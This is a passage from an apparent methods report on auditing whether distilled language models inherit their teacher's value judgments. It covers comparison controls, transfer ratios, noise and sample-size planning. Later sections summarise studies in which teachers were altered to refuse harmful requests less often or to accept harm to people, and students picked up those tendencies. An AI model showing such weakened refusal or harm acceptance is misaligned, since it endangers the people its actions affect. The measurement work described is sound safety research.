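A student that matches its teacher on nine edge cases in ten may have learned those judgments from the teacher, made the same judgments before distillation, or picked them up from text that almost every language model trains on. Agreement rates, divergences and value profiles measure how close two models are, but they can't distinguish between these explanations. The tester needs other models for comparison to do that.

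### Models that agree without copying

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 on 500 moral questions from an existing benchmark. Pairs of these models, each from a different developer, gave the same verdict 91.2% of the time on average. Human annotators agreed with one another 88.1% of the time. A student that matched Claude on 91% of these questions would be about as close to Claude as a competitor's model is.

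Asking for reasons wouldn't show whether a student's judgments came from its teacher, because models tend to give similar reasons. On the everyday-morality questions, models and annotators also picked the principles behind a verdict of "wrong", such as harm or honesty. The overlap between two sets of picks (principles in both, divided by principles in either) averaged 0.69 for the models and 0.42 for the people.

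Models even share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models, those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. An odd answer shared by student and teacher is therefore weak evidence of copying until the tester knows how many other models give it.

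### Four comparisons

An audit needs four comparison models, each of which tests a different explanation for a match between student and teacher.

| Comparison model | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| The student before distillation | The student already judged this way |
| A student of a different teacher, trained on the same prompts | Any teacher would have had this effect |
| A student trained without a teacher's signal | More training on these prompts was enough |
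| A second student of the same teacher, with another random seed | The result is an accident of one training run |

The earlier student used for comparison has to be a version that the teacher had not yet influenced. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied twelve public models that other groups had built by further training students distilled from DeepSeek's R1. They used Rawat and colleagues' test, which compares a model with an earlier version of itself. On mathematics prompts, the test identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve when the earlier version was the original Qwen model, but of only three when it was the already distilled student, because that comparison covered only the later training. On conversation prompts, the test did badly with either version. A developer who compares this month's student with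 last month's could miss inheritance in the same way if both learned from the same teacher.

*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) used a different teacher as a control. The researchers trained some students on text from a watermarked model and control students on text that an unmarked version of the model generated from the same prompts. A detector flagged about 80% of the texts from students trained on watermarked text and 1.3% to 1.4% of those from the control students. The detector's threshold was meant to give 1% false alarms, so the control results suggest that distillation alone raised the rate slightly.

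A student without any teacher signal is harder to create when the student is a language model, because training needs some text as its target. The developer could use human answers to the same prompts, but these bring in their writers' judgments. The developer could also use answers the student wrote before distillation. Training on these should leave its judgments roughly unchanged, with the same prompts and number of training steps as the distilled student.

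The second training run controls for the chance variation that Cui and Pei found among students of the same teacher. If both students become stricter about kind lies, the shift probably comes from the teacher or the method, and comparing them with the other teacher's student helps to identify which. If only one becomes stricter, chance is the more likely cause.

An outsider can't train any of these controls, but can use unrelated public models as a rough substitute. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's similarity to its suspected parent with its similarity to control models that do the same kind of work. For a French-language model that writes Python, the best controls are other French-language models that write Python. Jang and colleagues compare the student's distance from each candidate teacher with the other candidates' distances from that teacher,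 which corrects for a teacher that is close to every model. These comparisons can show that a student is unusually close to a teacher, but not whether it was already that close before distillation.

### Students of another teacher

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) introduced the control with a second teacher. To show why it is needed, they describe three independently trained image classifiers that are right on 55%, 75% and 95% of test images. The worst and the best can agree on at most 60% of images, while the middle one and the best must agree on at least 70%. The middle classifier looks like a better copy of the best one only because it makes fewer mistakes than the worst.

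Stanton and colleagues trained one student on a teacher and another, in the same way, on an independent teacher, then compared both students with the first teacher. In their main test, each teacher combined five classifiers that sorted small photographs into 100 categories. With the best training recipe, the student agreed with its teacher 86% of the time. Students of the independent teacher often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much, so most of that agreement was not specific to the teacher.

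They also found that students often fail to match their teachers even when they could. A student with the same architecture as its teacher could in principle have copied it exactly, yet the two agreed on only about 77% of test images. More examples would not have solved this, because even on the student's own training images, the two agreed on only 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000.

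To find the cause, the researchers started students at points between random weights and the teacher's finished weights. A student that started a quarter of the way to the teacher still ended up disagreeing with it substantially, but one that started three-eighths of the way reached nearly 100% agreement. A perfect copy existed, and ordinary training from a distant starting point didn't find it. Some of the scatter in a student's value judgments may have the same cause, so a mismatch doesn't show that the student was too small or that its training data lacked the right cases. (Language models usually begin distillation from trained weights, which may make the problem milder.)

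*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) re-examined these results using a different control, a student trained on the correct labels. With a tenth of the training images, the label-trained student was right 35% of the time, and distillation added 25 percentage points. With all the images, it was right 74% of the time, and distillation added 2 points. Softening the labels without a teacher added less than one point in both cases, so the teacher's probabilities carried real information. The distilled student agreed with its teacher more than the label-trained student did, and this difference was larger when the accuracy gain was larger, though agreement never reached 100%. The control student should therefore get as much data as the distilled one. If it gets less, some of the apparent inheritance may come from the difference in data.

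### Similarity beyond both controls

*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) is the largest study of this kind. Its 2026 version covers 4,189 trained models across nine architectures and seven image, sound and text datasets. In the main experiments, students had the same architecture as their teachers. Most setups used three teachers that differed only in random seed, and ten students per teacher at each setting.

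The study used two controls. The independent control was trained on the correct labels from the same starting weights as the teacher, but with the examples in a different order. The uniform control was trained with the distillation loss, but with the teacher's probabilities replaced by equal probabilities for every answer. This kept the form of the training while removing all information from the teacher.

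Mason-Williams and colleagues count knowledge as transferred only if the student is significantly more similar to the teacher than both controls are, on most of four measures. Two of these measure the distance between the models' probabilities. The other two measure how often the models differ in their top answer and in their ranking of all the answers. The table gives agreement on the top answer for one teacher in each setup. The students' training put 90% of the weight on matching the teacher and 10% on the labels. For the uniform control, the table uses the setting that agreed best with the teacher.

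| Setup | Student | Independent control | Uniform control |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers in photographs | 95.8% | 95.5% | 95.8% |
| Objects in photographs | 84.9% | 84.7% | 81.0% |
| Objects, teacher trained on distorted images | 86.4% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| Next character in Shakespeare | 81.8% | 75.4% | 75.8% |

On house numbers, the student agreed with its teacher 95.8% of the time, and so did a control that had learned nothing from the teacher. Of the three house-number teachers, one passed on clear similarity at most settings and another passed on little or none, so an audit of a single training run could have found either result. In many image and sound experiments, the uniform control was the most accurate model, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show that a student learned from its teacher.

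When students did move closer to their teachers, agreement rose most where the teacher was wrong. In the Shakespeare experiment, it rose by up to 10 percentage points over the best control on characters the teacher got wrong, and by just over 2 points on those it got right. With the object classifiers, agreement on the teacher's errors rose by about 0.2 points for the first teacher, which had learned its training images almost perfectly, and by about 12 points for the teacher trained on distorted images, which fitted its training data less well.

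The training loss explains much of this. If the teacher has weight α, the gradient on the student's score for a wrong answer *k* is

$$p_k^{S}-\alpha\,p_k^{T}$$

where $p_k^S$ and $p_k^T$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give it. The gradient is zero when the student's probability is α times the teacher's. A teacher that gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.30 therefore pulls a student with α = 0.9 towards 0.27, while training on labels alone would pull it towards 0. Where the teacher agrees with the labels, it has little to add. The size of the asymmetry is partly a ceiling effect, though, because the controls already agreed with the teacher on most of what it got right and had less room to rise.

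Mason-Williams and colleagues also planted an error in a Shakespeare teacher by training it on text in which "tha" replaced every "the". They then counted how often each model completed "th" as "tha". The teacher did so 454 times, the independent control 106 times, and a student with 90% of the weight on the teacher 436 times. The count fell to 199 with equal weight on teacher and labels, and to 106, the same as the control, with 10% on the teacher.

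These language models are very small. The Shakespeare teacher has a vocabulary of 65 characters and, judging by its dimensions, about 10 million parameters, and it makes no value judgments that a student could inherit. The study is therefore more useful for designing controls than for estimating how much of a modern model's judgment its student will inherit.

### Agreement on unusual verdicts

Edge cases have no correct answer, so a tester can't split them by whether the teacher was right. That split was informative because the labels gave every model the same answer, so a student could learn something specific to its teacher only where the teacher disagreed with the labels. For value judgments, the verdict that most models give can replace the label. If the student agrees with its teacher on cases where the teacher disagrees with most other models, their shared training text is unlikely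 to explain the agreement.

The tester first runs every case through a panel of models unrelated to the teacher or student and records the majority verdict. Suppose the teacher agrees with the panel on 160 of 200 cases and disagrees on 40. The control student was trained on the same prompts by a different teacher.

| Agreement with the teacher | Teacher sides with the panel (160) | Teacher departs from the panel (40) | All 200 |
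|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 132 (82.5%) | 28 (70%) | 160 (80%) |
| Control student | 152 (95%) | 8 (20%) | 160 (80%) |

Raw agreement with the teacher is 80% for both students. The control student reaches this figure by giving the common verdict almost everywhere, while the teacher's own student matches 70% of the teacher's unusual verdicts. The teacher's student also disagrees with the panel on 28 cases where the teacher agrees with it, perhaps because the student learned that its teacher is strict and applied this too widely.

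The student's 70% may include chance agreement. With only two possible verdicts, any departure from the panel on those 40 cases counts as agreement with the teacher, so a student that answered at random would score 50%. Chance agreement can be corrected for by subtracting the rate at which each model departs from the panel when the teacher does not. This leaves 52.5 points for the student (70 − 17.5), 15 for the control (20 − 5), and 0 for random answers.

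The same idea works with judgment probabilities. The tester adds the panel to the line fit as a second predictor:

$$\ln\frac{q_i}{1-q_i}=a+b\,t_i+c\,m_i+e_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the student's judgment probability on case *i*, $t_i$ is the teacher's log-odds and $m_i$ is the panel's average log-odds. The slope *b* now measures how much the student follows the teacher beyond what the panel average predicts. A larger *b* for the student than for the control student is evidence that the student inherited the teacher's judgments. Noise in the teacher's estimates flattens this slope as it did the original one, so the slope still needs the correction with two teacher samples.

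There is a precedent for using other models as the baseline in Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They measured shared wrong answers among 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they estimated from the other 36 models how often two wrong answers to a given question coincide, since some questions have one very tempting wrong option. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the two models' error rates and $\bar h$ is that average rate of coincidence, the expected agreement is

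$$\frac{p_ip_j}{p_i+p_j-p_ip_j}\,\bar h$$

The fraction is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. For two models that are each wrong 40% of the time, it is 0.16/0.64, or 0.25. If their answers match 60% of the time when both models are wrong, expected agreement is 0.15, almost twice the 0.08 expected if models chose wrong answers at random on four-option questions. Even after this correction, most pairs agreed more than expected. On a kappa-like scale where 0 is the expected level, the pairs whose writing differed most still averaged 0.09. So a small excess over the panel is normal, and only the control students can show how much is normal for a given student.

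Unusual verdicts can also be unstable. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva reworded dilemmas, average agreement between models rose by 1.8 percentage points in scenarios where at least one model changed its verdict. This suggests that many of the changes were from an unusual verdict to the common one. The tester should therefore keep an unusual verdict only if the teacher repeats it in fresh samples and when the dilemma is paraphrased.

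If several panel members also learned from the student's teacher, the teacher's unusual verdicts will look common and drop out of the test. The student's base model may already have shared some of these verdicts, so the student should also answer these cases before distillation.

### The transfer ratio

It's often useful to say how much of the distance to its teacher a student has covered. The transfer ratio is the student's change divided by the gap between the teacher and the untrained student:

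$$\text{transfer ratio}=\frac{S_{\text{after}}-S_{\text{before}}}{T-S_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose a teacher accepts kind lies 30% of the time, and distillation takes the student from 50% to 36%. The student has closed 14 of the 20 points between it and the teacher, a ratio of 0.70. If a control student without a teacher signal also fell, from 50% to 40%, then the distilled student would probably have moved ten of those 14 points anyway. The remaining four points give a ratio of 4/20, or 0.20.

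Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, build this correction into their definition of the transfer ratio. They weakened a teacher's tendency to refuse harmful requests and trained students on its answers to harmless prompts. They trained control students on the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts. The ratio divides the difference between the two students by the difference between the two versions of the teacher. In one Qwen condition, altering the teacher raised its rate of unsafe answers from 4% to 23%. The student reached 12% and the control student 6%, which gives a ratio of 0.32. The ratio would have been 0.42 if the baseline had been the original model's 4% instead of the control student's 6%.

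The ratio is unreliable when the gap is small. With the mildest alteration, the Qwen teacher went from 4% to 5% unsafe answers, and the student had 7% against the control's 6%. The resulting ratio of 1.00 looks like complete transfer, but it rests on a difference of one prompt in 100 for each pair. The ratio is also unreliable when the student changes little. One Llama student gave one fewer unsafe answer than its control while the teacher's rate had risen by 13 points, for a ratio of −0.08. Under the strongest alteration, the gap partly reflected broken text, because 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were degenerate. The ratio works much better for the planted "tha", because the gap is wide and the behavior is simple. With the independent control as the baseline, the ratio is 330/348, or 0.95, for the student that relied most on its teacher.

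Like other averages, the ratio can equal a perfect 1 even if the student reverses the teacher on individual cases. It is undefined if the untrained student already matches the teacher's overall rate, no matter how much the two differ case by case. Sharpening can push the ratio above 1 on cases that lean one way. For example, if the teacher's probability is 0.70 and distillation moves the student's from 0.50 to 0.93, the ratio is 2.15.

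The tester can avoid the averaging by fitting a line that predicts the student's change on each case from its initial gap to the teacher, but this introduces another error. The student's score before training is used to calculate both the change and the gap, so chance errors in that score can make an unchanged student seem to have moved towards its teacher. Two independent samples of the untrained student solve this problem too, if the tester uses one to calculate the gap and the other to calculate the change.

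## How many cases and how many samples

A tester needs to know how much a teacher and a perfect copy of it could differ by chance, and then use enough cases and samples to detect the smallest change that would matter.

### Where the noise comes from

Chance enters a drift test in four main places, and more data helps with only some of them.

| Source of noise | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| Which cases the tester happened to choose | More cases |
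| The models' random sampling | More cases, or more answers per case |
| The scorer that labels the replies | More than one scorer |
| The student's training run | More students of the same teacher |

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that a large test can still mislead when it relies on one judge and one prompt wording. Three judge models scored 4,676 match-ups from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies, under five prompt wordings. A 95% confidence interval based on one judge and one wording should contain the average over all judges and wordings about 95% of the time. With 2,000 match-ups, it did so only 78% of the time, because the extra data narrowed the interval around the result for that judge and wording rather than around the overall average.

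On a safety benchmark, Messing traced 43.8% of the variance in the average score to differences between the three judges. Kaplan found that the scorer accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise, but Kaplan had one scorer label the same 600 replies twice. It repeated its label 98.5% of the time, which shows how consistent that scorer is but not whether another would agree with it. Messing's figure includes differences in leniency, which mostly cancel when the same judge scores both teacher and student. The scorer's share of the noise in a drift test probably lies between the two figures, so it is worth having a second scorer label a sample of the replies.

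A developer deciding whether to release a particular student can ignore training noise. For measuring what a teacher or method does to students in general, one student is only one sample, however many cases it answers. Kaplan trained some models twice with different random seeds. The two Qwen models trained only on harmful advice drifted by 12.1 and 12.4 percentage points, and the two Llama models by 30.6 and 25.3. Each pair agrees within its margins of error, but the Llama results show that a second run could move the estimate by five points.

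Hardware and software can also add a little noise. Kaplan's readings of the same unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between servers, so the teacher and student should run on the same server where possible.

### Why edge cases cost more

If a model gives a verdict with probability *p* and the tester asks *n* times, the estimate has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of

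$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The product *p*(1 − *p*) peaks at 0.25 when the model is evenly split. At a probability of 0.95 it is 0.0475, so an evenly split case needs about five times as many answers to measure with the same precision. The same formula applies to an agreement rate if each model answers each case once, with the rate in place of *p* and the number of cases in place of *n*.

| Standard error, in percentage points | Probability or rate near 50% | Probability or rate of 95% |
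|---|---|---|
| One case, 5 answers | 22 | 9.7 |
| One case, 20 answers | 11 | 4.9 |
| One case, 100 answers | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Agreement rate, 100 cases | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Agreement rate, 400 cases | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Agreement rate, 800 cases | 1.8 | 0.8 |

A 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error. For an evenly split case, 20 answers give a margin of about 20 percentage points in either direction, and halving it takes four times as many answers.

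Edge cases need many samples only if the tester measures change in percentage points. Kaplan calculates that telling a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. That difference is about 0.82 in log-odds. The same shift from an even split would move the probability from 0.50 to 0.69, which about 100 replies from each model would detect. Edge cases are noisy, but a given shift in log-odds changes their probabilities the most.

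### Comparing the models case by case

The teacher and student should answer the same cases, and the tester should subtract their results case by case before averaging. Some dilemmas draw more "acceptable" verdicts than others from almost any model, and subtraction removes that shared effect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the resulting reduction in noise "free".

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much pairing and averaging can help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If a tester compares only the overall scores of two models that each solve about half the problems, a difference must reach 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers that threshold to 8 points, and so does averaging many answers per problem. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

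On edge cases, pairing helps little unless each model answers each case repeatedly, because the randomness in a single answer to a close question hides most of what the two models have in common. For a perfect copy on the five dilemmas, pairing reduces the variance of the measured difference by only 8% with one answer per case, but by 73% with 30.

When each model answers each case once, the standard paired test is McNemar's. It ignores the cases where the verdicts match and compares the two kinds of flip. If *b* cases went from "acceptable" to "unacceptable" and *c* went the other way,

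$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

A *z* above 1.96 or below -1.96 is significant at the 5% level. On 100 cases like the five dilemmas, student C, which shifted towards honesty, would have about 35 flips one way and 12 the other. That gives a *z* of 3.4, which chance would produce less than once in 1,000 tests. A perfect copy would have about 23 flips each way. The test is based on the net change, so it does not detect sharpening or scatter either.

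With several answers per case, the tester can use the bootstrap instead. From a set of 200 cases, a program draws 200 at random, allowing repeats, and takes all the answers to each case it draws. It then recalculates the average difference. After, say, 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. The same procedure works for the slope of the log-odds line, kappa or a Bradley–Terry strength. Wang shows that with one answer per case, the bootstrap gives almost the same result as the sign test, of which McNemar's test is a version.

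The program has to draw whole cases because 30 answers to one dilemma don't count as 30 separate dilemmas. Paraphrases and close variants of a case belong together for the same reason. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Grouping the questions by passage made the standard errors three times as large. On a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, grouping the versions of each question made them 1.9 times as large.

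Some published intervals count only the variation between reruns of the same tasks. The intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents, are of this kind, and they separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing reanalysed the results and also allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agents, the intervals separated none of the pairs. Rerun-only intervals are appropriate if the tester cares only about those exact cases, which might be true of a company's own list of difficult policy decisions.

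### More cases or more answers

Miller's formula shows how cases and answers trade off. With *n* unrelated cases and *K* answers per case from each model, the standard error of the average difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_S^2}{K}\right)}$$

Here $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_S^2$ are the averages of *p*(1 − *p*) over the cases for the teacher and the student, and $\omega^2$ is the variance across cases of the true difference between teacher and student, which comes from scatter and sharpening. Adding cases shrinks the whole expression, but collecting more answers per case shrinks only the second term in the brackets.

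For a fixed total number of answers, a new case is always at least as useful as another answer to an old one. Messing's simulations on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, support this. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that collected the same number of answers by adding new questions first and then new prompt wordings.

Wang recommends averaging over many answers, which looks like the opposite advice. In Wang's paired comparisons, the models' randomness usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions did. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the error from random answers. But Wang was working with benchmarks of fixed size, where repeated answers are the only way to reduce the noise. Edge cases are somewhere in between. A tester can always write more, but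 each one needs checking and perhaps human judgments. If a case costs as much as *c* pairs of answers (one from each model), the cheapest number of answers per case is

$$K=\sqrt{c\times\frac{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_S^2}{\omega^2}}$$

Measuring sharpening and scatter takes repeated answers whatever the cost, because extra cases don't correct a flattened log-odds slope or separate scatter from chance.

Reading token probabilities, where possible, removes the answer noise. Lowering the temperature is not a substitute, because it can increase the variance between questions, which repeated answers can't reduce. Miller gives an example in which a model's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 0, they all become 0 or 1, which triples that variance.

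### What Kaplan's 30 questions could detect

In Kaplan's self-interest test, every configuration (a model with particular training and settings) answered all six paraphrases of each of the 30 questions twice, for 360 replies. The two sets of replies can be compared in a null test. Both sets come from the same model, so the true difference between them is zero and any measured difference is noise.

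Across 40 configurations, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 null tests, the number expected by chance. For the questions about accepting human oversight, it excluded zero in one. A tester with only a teacher and a student gets two null tests, which are too few to check the 5% error rate but enough to reveal a serious mistake in the analysis.

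A scorer that labelled every reply "acceptable" would also pass a null test, so the tester needs a positive control, a comparison where the true change is known. For this, Kaplan used models deliberately trained on harmful advice. A drift test could compare the teacher with itself at half the temperature. If the verdict is a single token, the log-odds slope should be 2.

Kaplan states precision as the minimum detectable drift, the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time. This is 2.8 standard errors. An estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the true change has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond that for 80% of estimates to reach the threshold. Requiring detection 90% of the time raises the minimum detectable drift by 16%.

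| Model | Usual rate of aligned answers | Minimum detectable drift, 30 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | about 95% | about 3 points |
| Qwen, reasoning off | about 85% | 6.5 to 8 points |
| Llama | about 63% | 8 to 11 points |

Precision improves with the square root of the number of questions. Detecting a 5-point drift in the two noisier rows would take 50 to 140 questions. Kaplan also used 35 harmful requests with no paraphrases, enough to detect only drifts of at least 11 to 23 points.

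The Llama row is the closest guide to edge cases, but its minimum detectable drift is probably too low for them. A model can average 63% by being nearly certain on most questions, which keeps its answers steady. If every case were evenly split, the randomness of the answers alone would put the minimum detectable drift at about 10 points with Kaplan's design. Any real variation between cases would raise it further.

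The six paraphrases gave less information than six separate questions would have, because correlation between them multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to 3, depending on the models. Paraphrases still guard against results that depend on one wording, but they can't replace new dilemmas.

### From a margin to a sample size

Finding no significant drift doesn't show that there is none, because a small enough test will find nothing in any student. To show that a student has kept its teacher's judgments, the tester needs an equivalence test. This starts with a margin, the largest change that would be acceptable. The student passes if the 90% confidence interval for its drift lies entirely within the margin. (The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, at the 5% level.)

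Kaplan reports how large a drift could remain hidden behind each null result, using the same 90% intervals. With reasoning on, the Qwen model trained on 75% harmful advice had an interval from −2.9 to +0.9 points, so its equivalence bound was 2.9 points. Llama trained on correct advice had an interval from −8.6 to +4.2 compared with the original model, a bound of 8.6. Neither drift was significant, but only the first result rules out a change of 5 points. (The Qwen result applies only with reasoning on, since the same model had drifted by 30 points with it off.)

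The tester should choose the margin before seeing any results. Kaplan's 5-point reference was not fixed in advance. An earlier paper by Kaplan, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), did set its margin beforehand. It used 0.3 points on a rating scale because its judge had not flagged any smaller effect as noticeable in pilot runs.

Suppose a developer will accept a student whose average rate of choosing honesty over kindness is within 5 percentage points of the teacher's. The developer estimates the variances from a pilot on a few dozen cases. For edge cases like the five dilemmas, $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_S^2$ are each about 0.23. Suppose also that the true difference between the models varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so $\omega^2$ is 0.15², or 0.0225.

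Estimating $\omega^2$ takes some care. With ten answers per case, the measured differences between a teacher and a perfect copy would have a standard deviation of about 21 points, although the true value is zero. The tester has to subtract the part due to random answers:

$$\hat\omega^2=\mathrm{Var}(\hat q_i-\hat p_i)-\text{average of }\frac{\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)+\hat q_i(1-\hat q_i)}{K-1}$$

where $\hat p_i$ and $\hat q_i$ are the measured probabilities for the teacher and student. Wang tested the same correction on MATH500 with five answers per question. Without it, the estimates were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

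If the student really is a perfect match on average, the number of cases that gives it an 80% chance of passing is

$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2}{0.05^2}\left(\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_S^2}{K}\right)$$

The 1.645 comes from the 90% interval, and the 1.282 from the 80% chance of passing. With 20 answers per case, the bracket is 0.0225 + 0.46/20 = 0.0455. Multiplying that by the fraction in front, about 3,426, gives 156 cases. The last column of the table assumes that writing and checking a case costs as much as 20 pairs of answers.

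| Answers per case | Cases needed | Answers from each model | Total cost, in pairs of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,653 | 1,653 | 34,713 |
| 10 | 235 | 2,350 | 7,050 |
| 20 | 156 | 3,120 | 6,240 |
| 30 | 130 | 3,900 | 6,500 |
| 100 | 93 | 9,300 | 11,160 |

The cheapest plan uses about 20 answers per case, as the formula for *K* predicts. The cost rises slowly on either side of 20, so anything from 10 to 30 is reasonable. If the tester could read token probabilities instead of sampling answers, 78 cases would be enough.

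With the 156 cases, the standard error is 1.7 points, so the 90% interval extends 2.8 points on either side of the estimate. The student passes if its measured drift is under 2.2 points. The same test would detect a drift of 4.8 points 80% of the time.

The tester usually needs to make two adjustments. If a tenth of the replies are hedges or refusals, the tester needs to ask about 22 times per case to get 20 verdicts. If the cases come in related groups that raise the variance by half, the test needs 234 cases instead of 156. The plan is also sized for a student with no drift. A student that had really drifted by 2 points, well within the margin, would pass only about half the time, and raising that to 80% would take 313 cases.

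Miller's example shows how much these plans depend on the variances. It uses a variance of 1/9, which means that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. But the assumptions stated in the paper give a variance of 1/12, which lowers the number to 727.

A claim of faithful copying also needs limits on the slope and on the scatter, and the bootstrap can supply an interval for each.

### Single cases and many values

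Judging each case separately takes far more answers than judging the average. To detect a change from 0.50 to 0.60 on one case 80% of the time, the tester needs about 385 answers from each model. For 200 cases, that comes to 77,000 answers from each. Detecting a 10-point shift in the average over the same 200 cases takes only two answers per case, or 400 from each model, if $\omega^2$ is again 0.0225. Finding out whether two models differ in any way is cheap. Gao and colleagues spent less than a dollar on each audit of a commercial service.

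Testing many cases also produces false alarms. Even if the student were a perfect copy of its teacher, about 10 of 200 cases would appear to have changed at a 5% significance level. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.025% here and raises the number of answers needed per case from 385 to about 1,000. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank *k* at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × *k*/*m*, and flags all cases up to that rank. On average, at most 5% of the flagged cases should be false alarms, which is usually good enough for a list that people will read through.

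The same problem arises with value profiles. If a tester compares teacher and student on 16 values with independent tests, a perfect copy has a 56% chance of showing at least one significant difference. A Bonferroni correction requires about 1.8 times as many cases to keep the same power. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models, re-analysed a public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction.

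A tester can avoid some of this by naming one or two values beforehand, or by exploring on one set of cases and confirming on another. It is normal for a result chosen for being large to shrink somewhat when retested. In Kaplan's preliminary test, self-interest answers had become about 18 points less aligned, but on the new questions the drop was only 12 points.

Equivalence tests have the reverse problem. Claiming that a student matches its teacher on all 16 values requires showing equivalence on every one. This needs no correction for false positives, but a perfect copy has 16 chances to fail. If it has an 80% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it will pass all of them only 3% of the time. Raising the chance of passing all 16 to 80% takes about twice as many cases for each value.

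### Shrinking a large set

Several methods cut a benchmark down to a small fraction of its questions, which would reduce the testing needed. They mostly aim to preserve scores or rankings, which don't reliably show whether two similar models differ on edge cases.

*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measures the smallest score gap between two models that a shortened benchmark ranks correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, no method could reliably rank models 3.5 points apart. With about 250 questions, most methods could separate models 2 points apart, but choosing questions at random worked about as well as the specialised methods. Among 32 models of the same size, 51% of the pairwise comparisons were unlikely to be preserved in a 25-question version. These methods are least reliable when two models have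 similar scores, as students and teachers often do.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, cut safety benchmarks by 80% to 99.9% and kept a rank correlation above 0.90 with the full results. Their method places every model on a single safety scale, so a student that had become stricter on some cases and more lenient on others could keep the same score. For their fixed subsets, they also drop questions that nearly all models answer alike, which removes the cases where an unusual student would stand out most. Their adaptive version chooses different questions for each model, so the teacher and student would not answer the same cases.

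Random selection is safer for a drift test. In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that a random tenth of a text benchmark estimated models' full scores to within 3.2 points on average, and a random half to within 1.05. Their own selection method reduced the error for a tenth only to 2.7 points. Large errors were rare and tended to affect all the models together, because similar models find the same questions easy. They mention distillation as one cause of that similarity. Shared errors distort estimates of each model's score, but they largely cancel when a tester subtracts a teacher's results from its student's.

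None of these studies tested value judgments. To shorten a set of edge cases, a tester can group them by the pair of values involved and by how strongly the teacher leans, then draw at random from each group. The student and the teacher should then answer the same cases.

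## What published measurements of inheritance have found

Researchers have tested whether students inherit dispositions ranging from a fondness for owls to a willingness to accept harm to people. They usually give a teacher the disposition, train a student on unrelated answers from that teacher, and measure how often the student shows the disposition. Results vary from nearly complete inheritance to none, depending on the models and the training data.

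### Opposite teachers, the same reasoning questions

Tang and Yen ran the experiment closest to a test of value judgments. They measured harm avoidance with ManagerBench, a set of scenarios in which a model running an operation must choose between achieving its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. They created teachers with opposite dispositions by training two copies of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, such as a rollout that would hurt users for three months and help them afterwards. One copy learned to continue each scenario by sparing the people affected, and the other by accepting the harm. The first then avoided harm in 56.3% of the ManagerBench scenarios and the second in 24.9%, compared with 50.6% for the unaltered model.

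An earlier pilot had shown that the format of the teacher's training can matter more than its content. After a model learned to agree or disagree with personality statements, its rate of accepting harm rose from 47% to 74%. But the rate also rose to 65% in a model trained in the same format on statements unrelated to safety or personality, so the format alone had produced about two thirds of the change. Tang and Yen then switched to the scenarios and added a control teacher that learned only neutral habits, such as giving distances in metres. This teacher's harm avoidance did not differ significantly from the unaltered model's.

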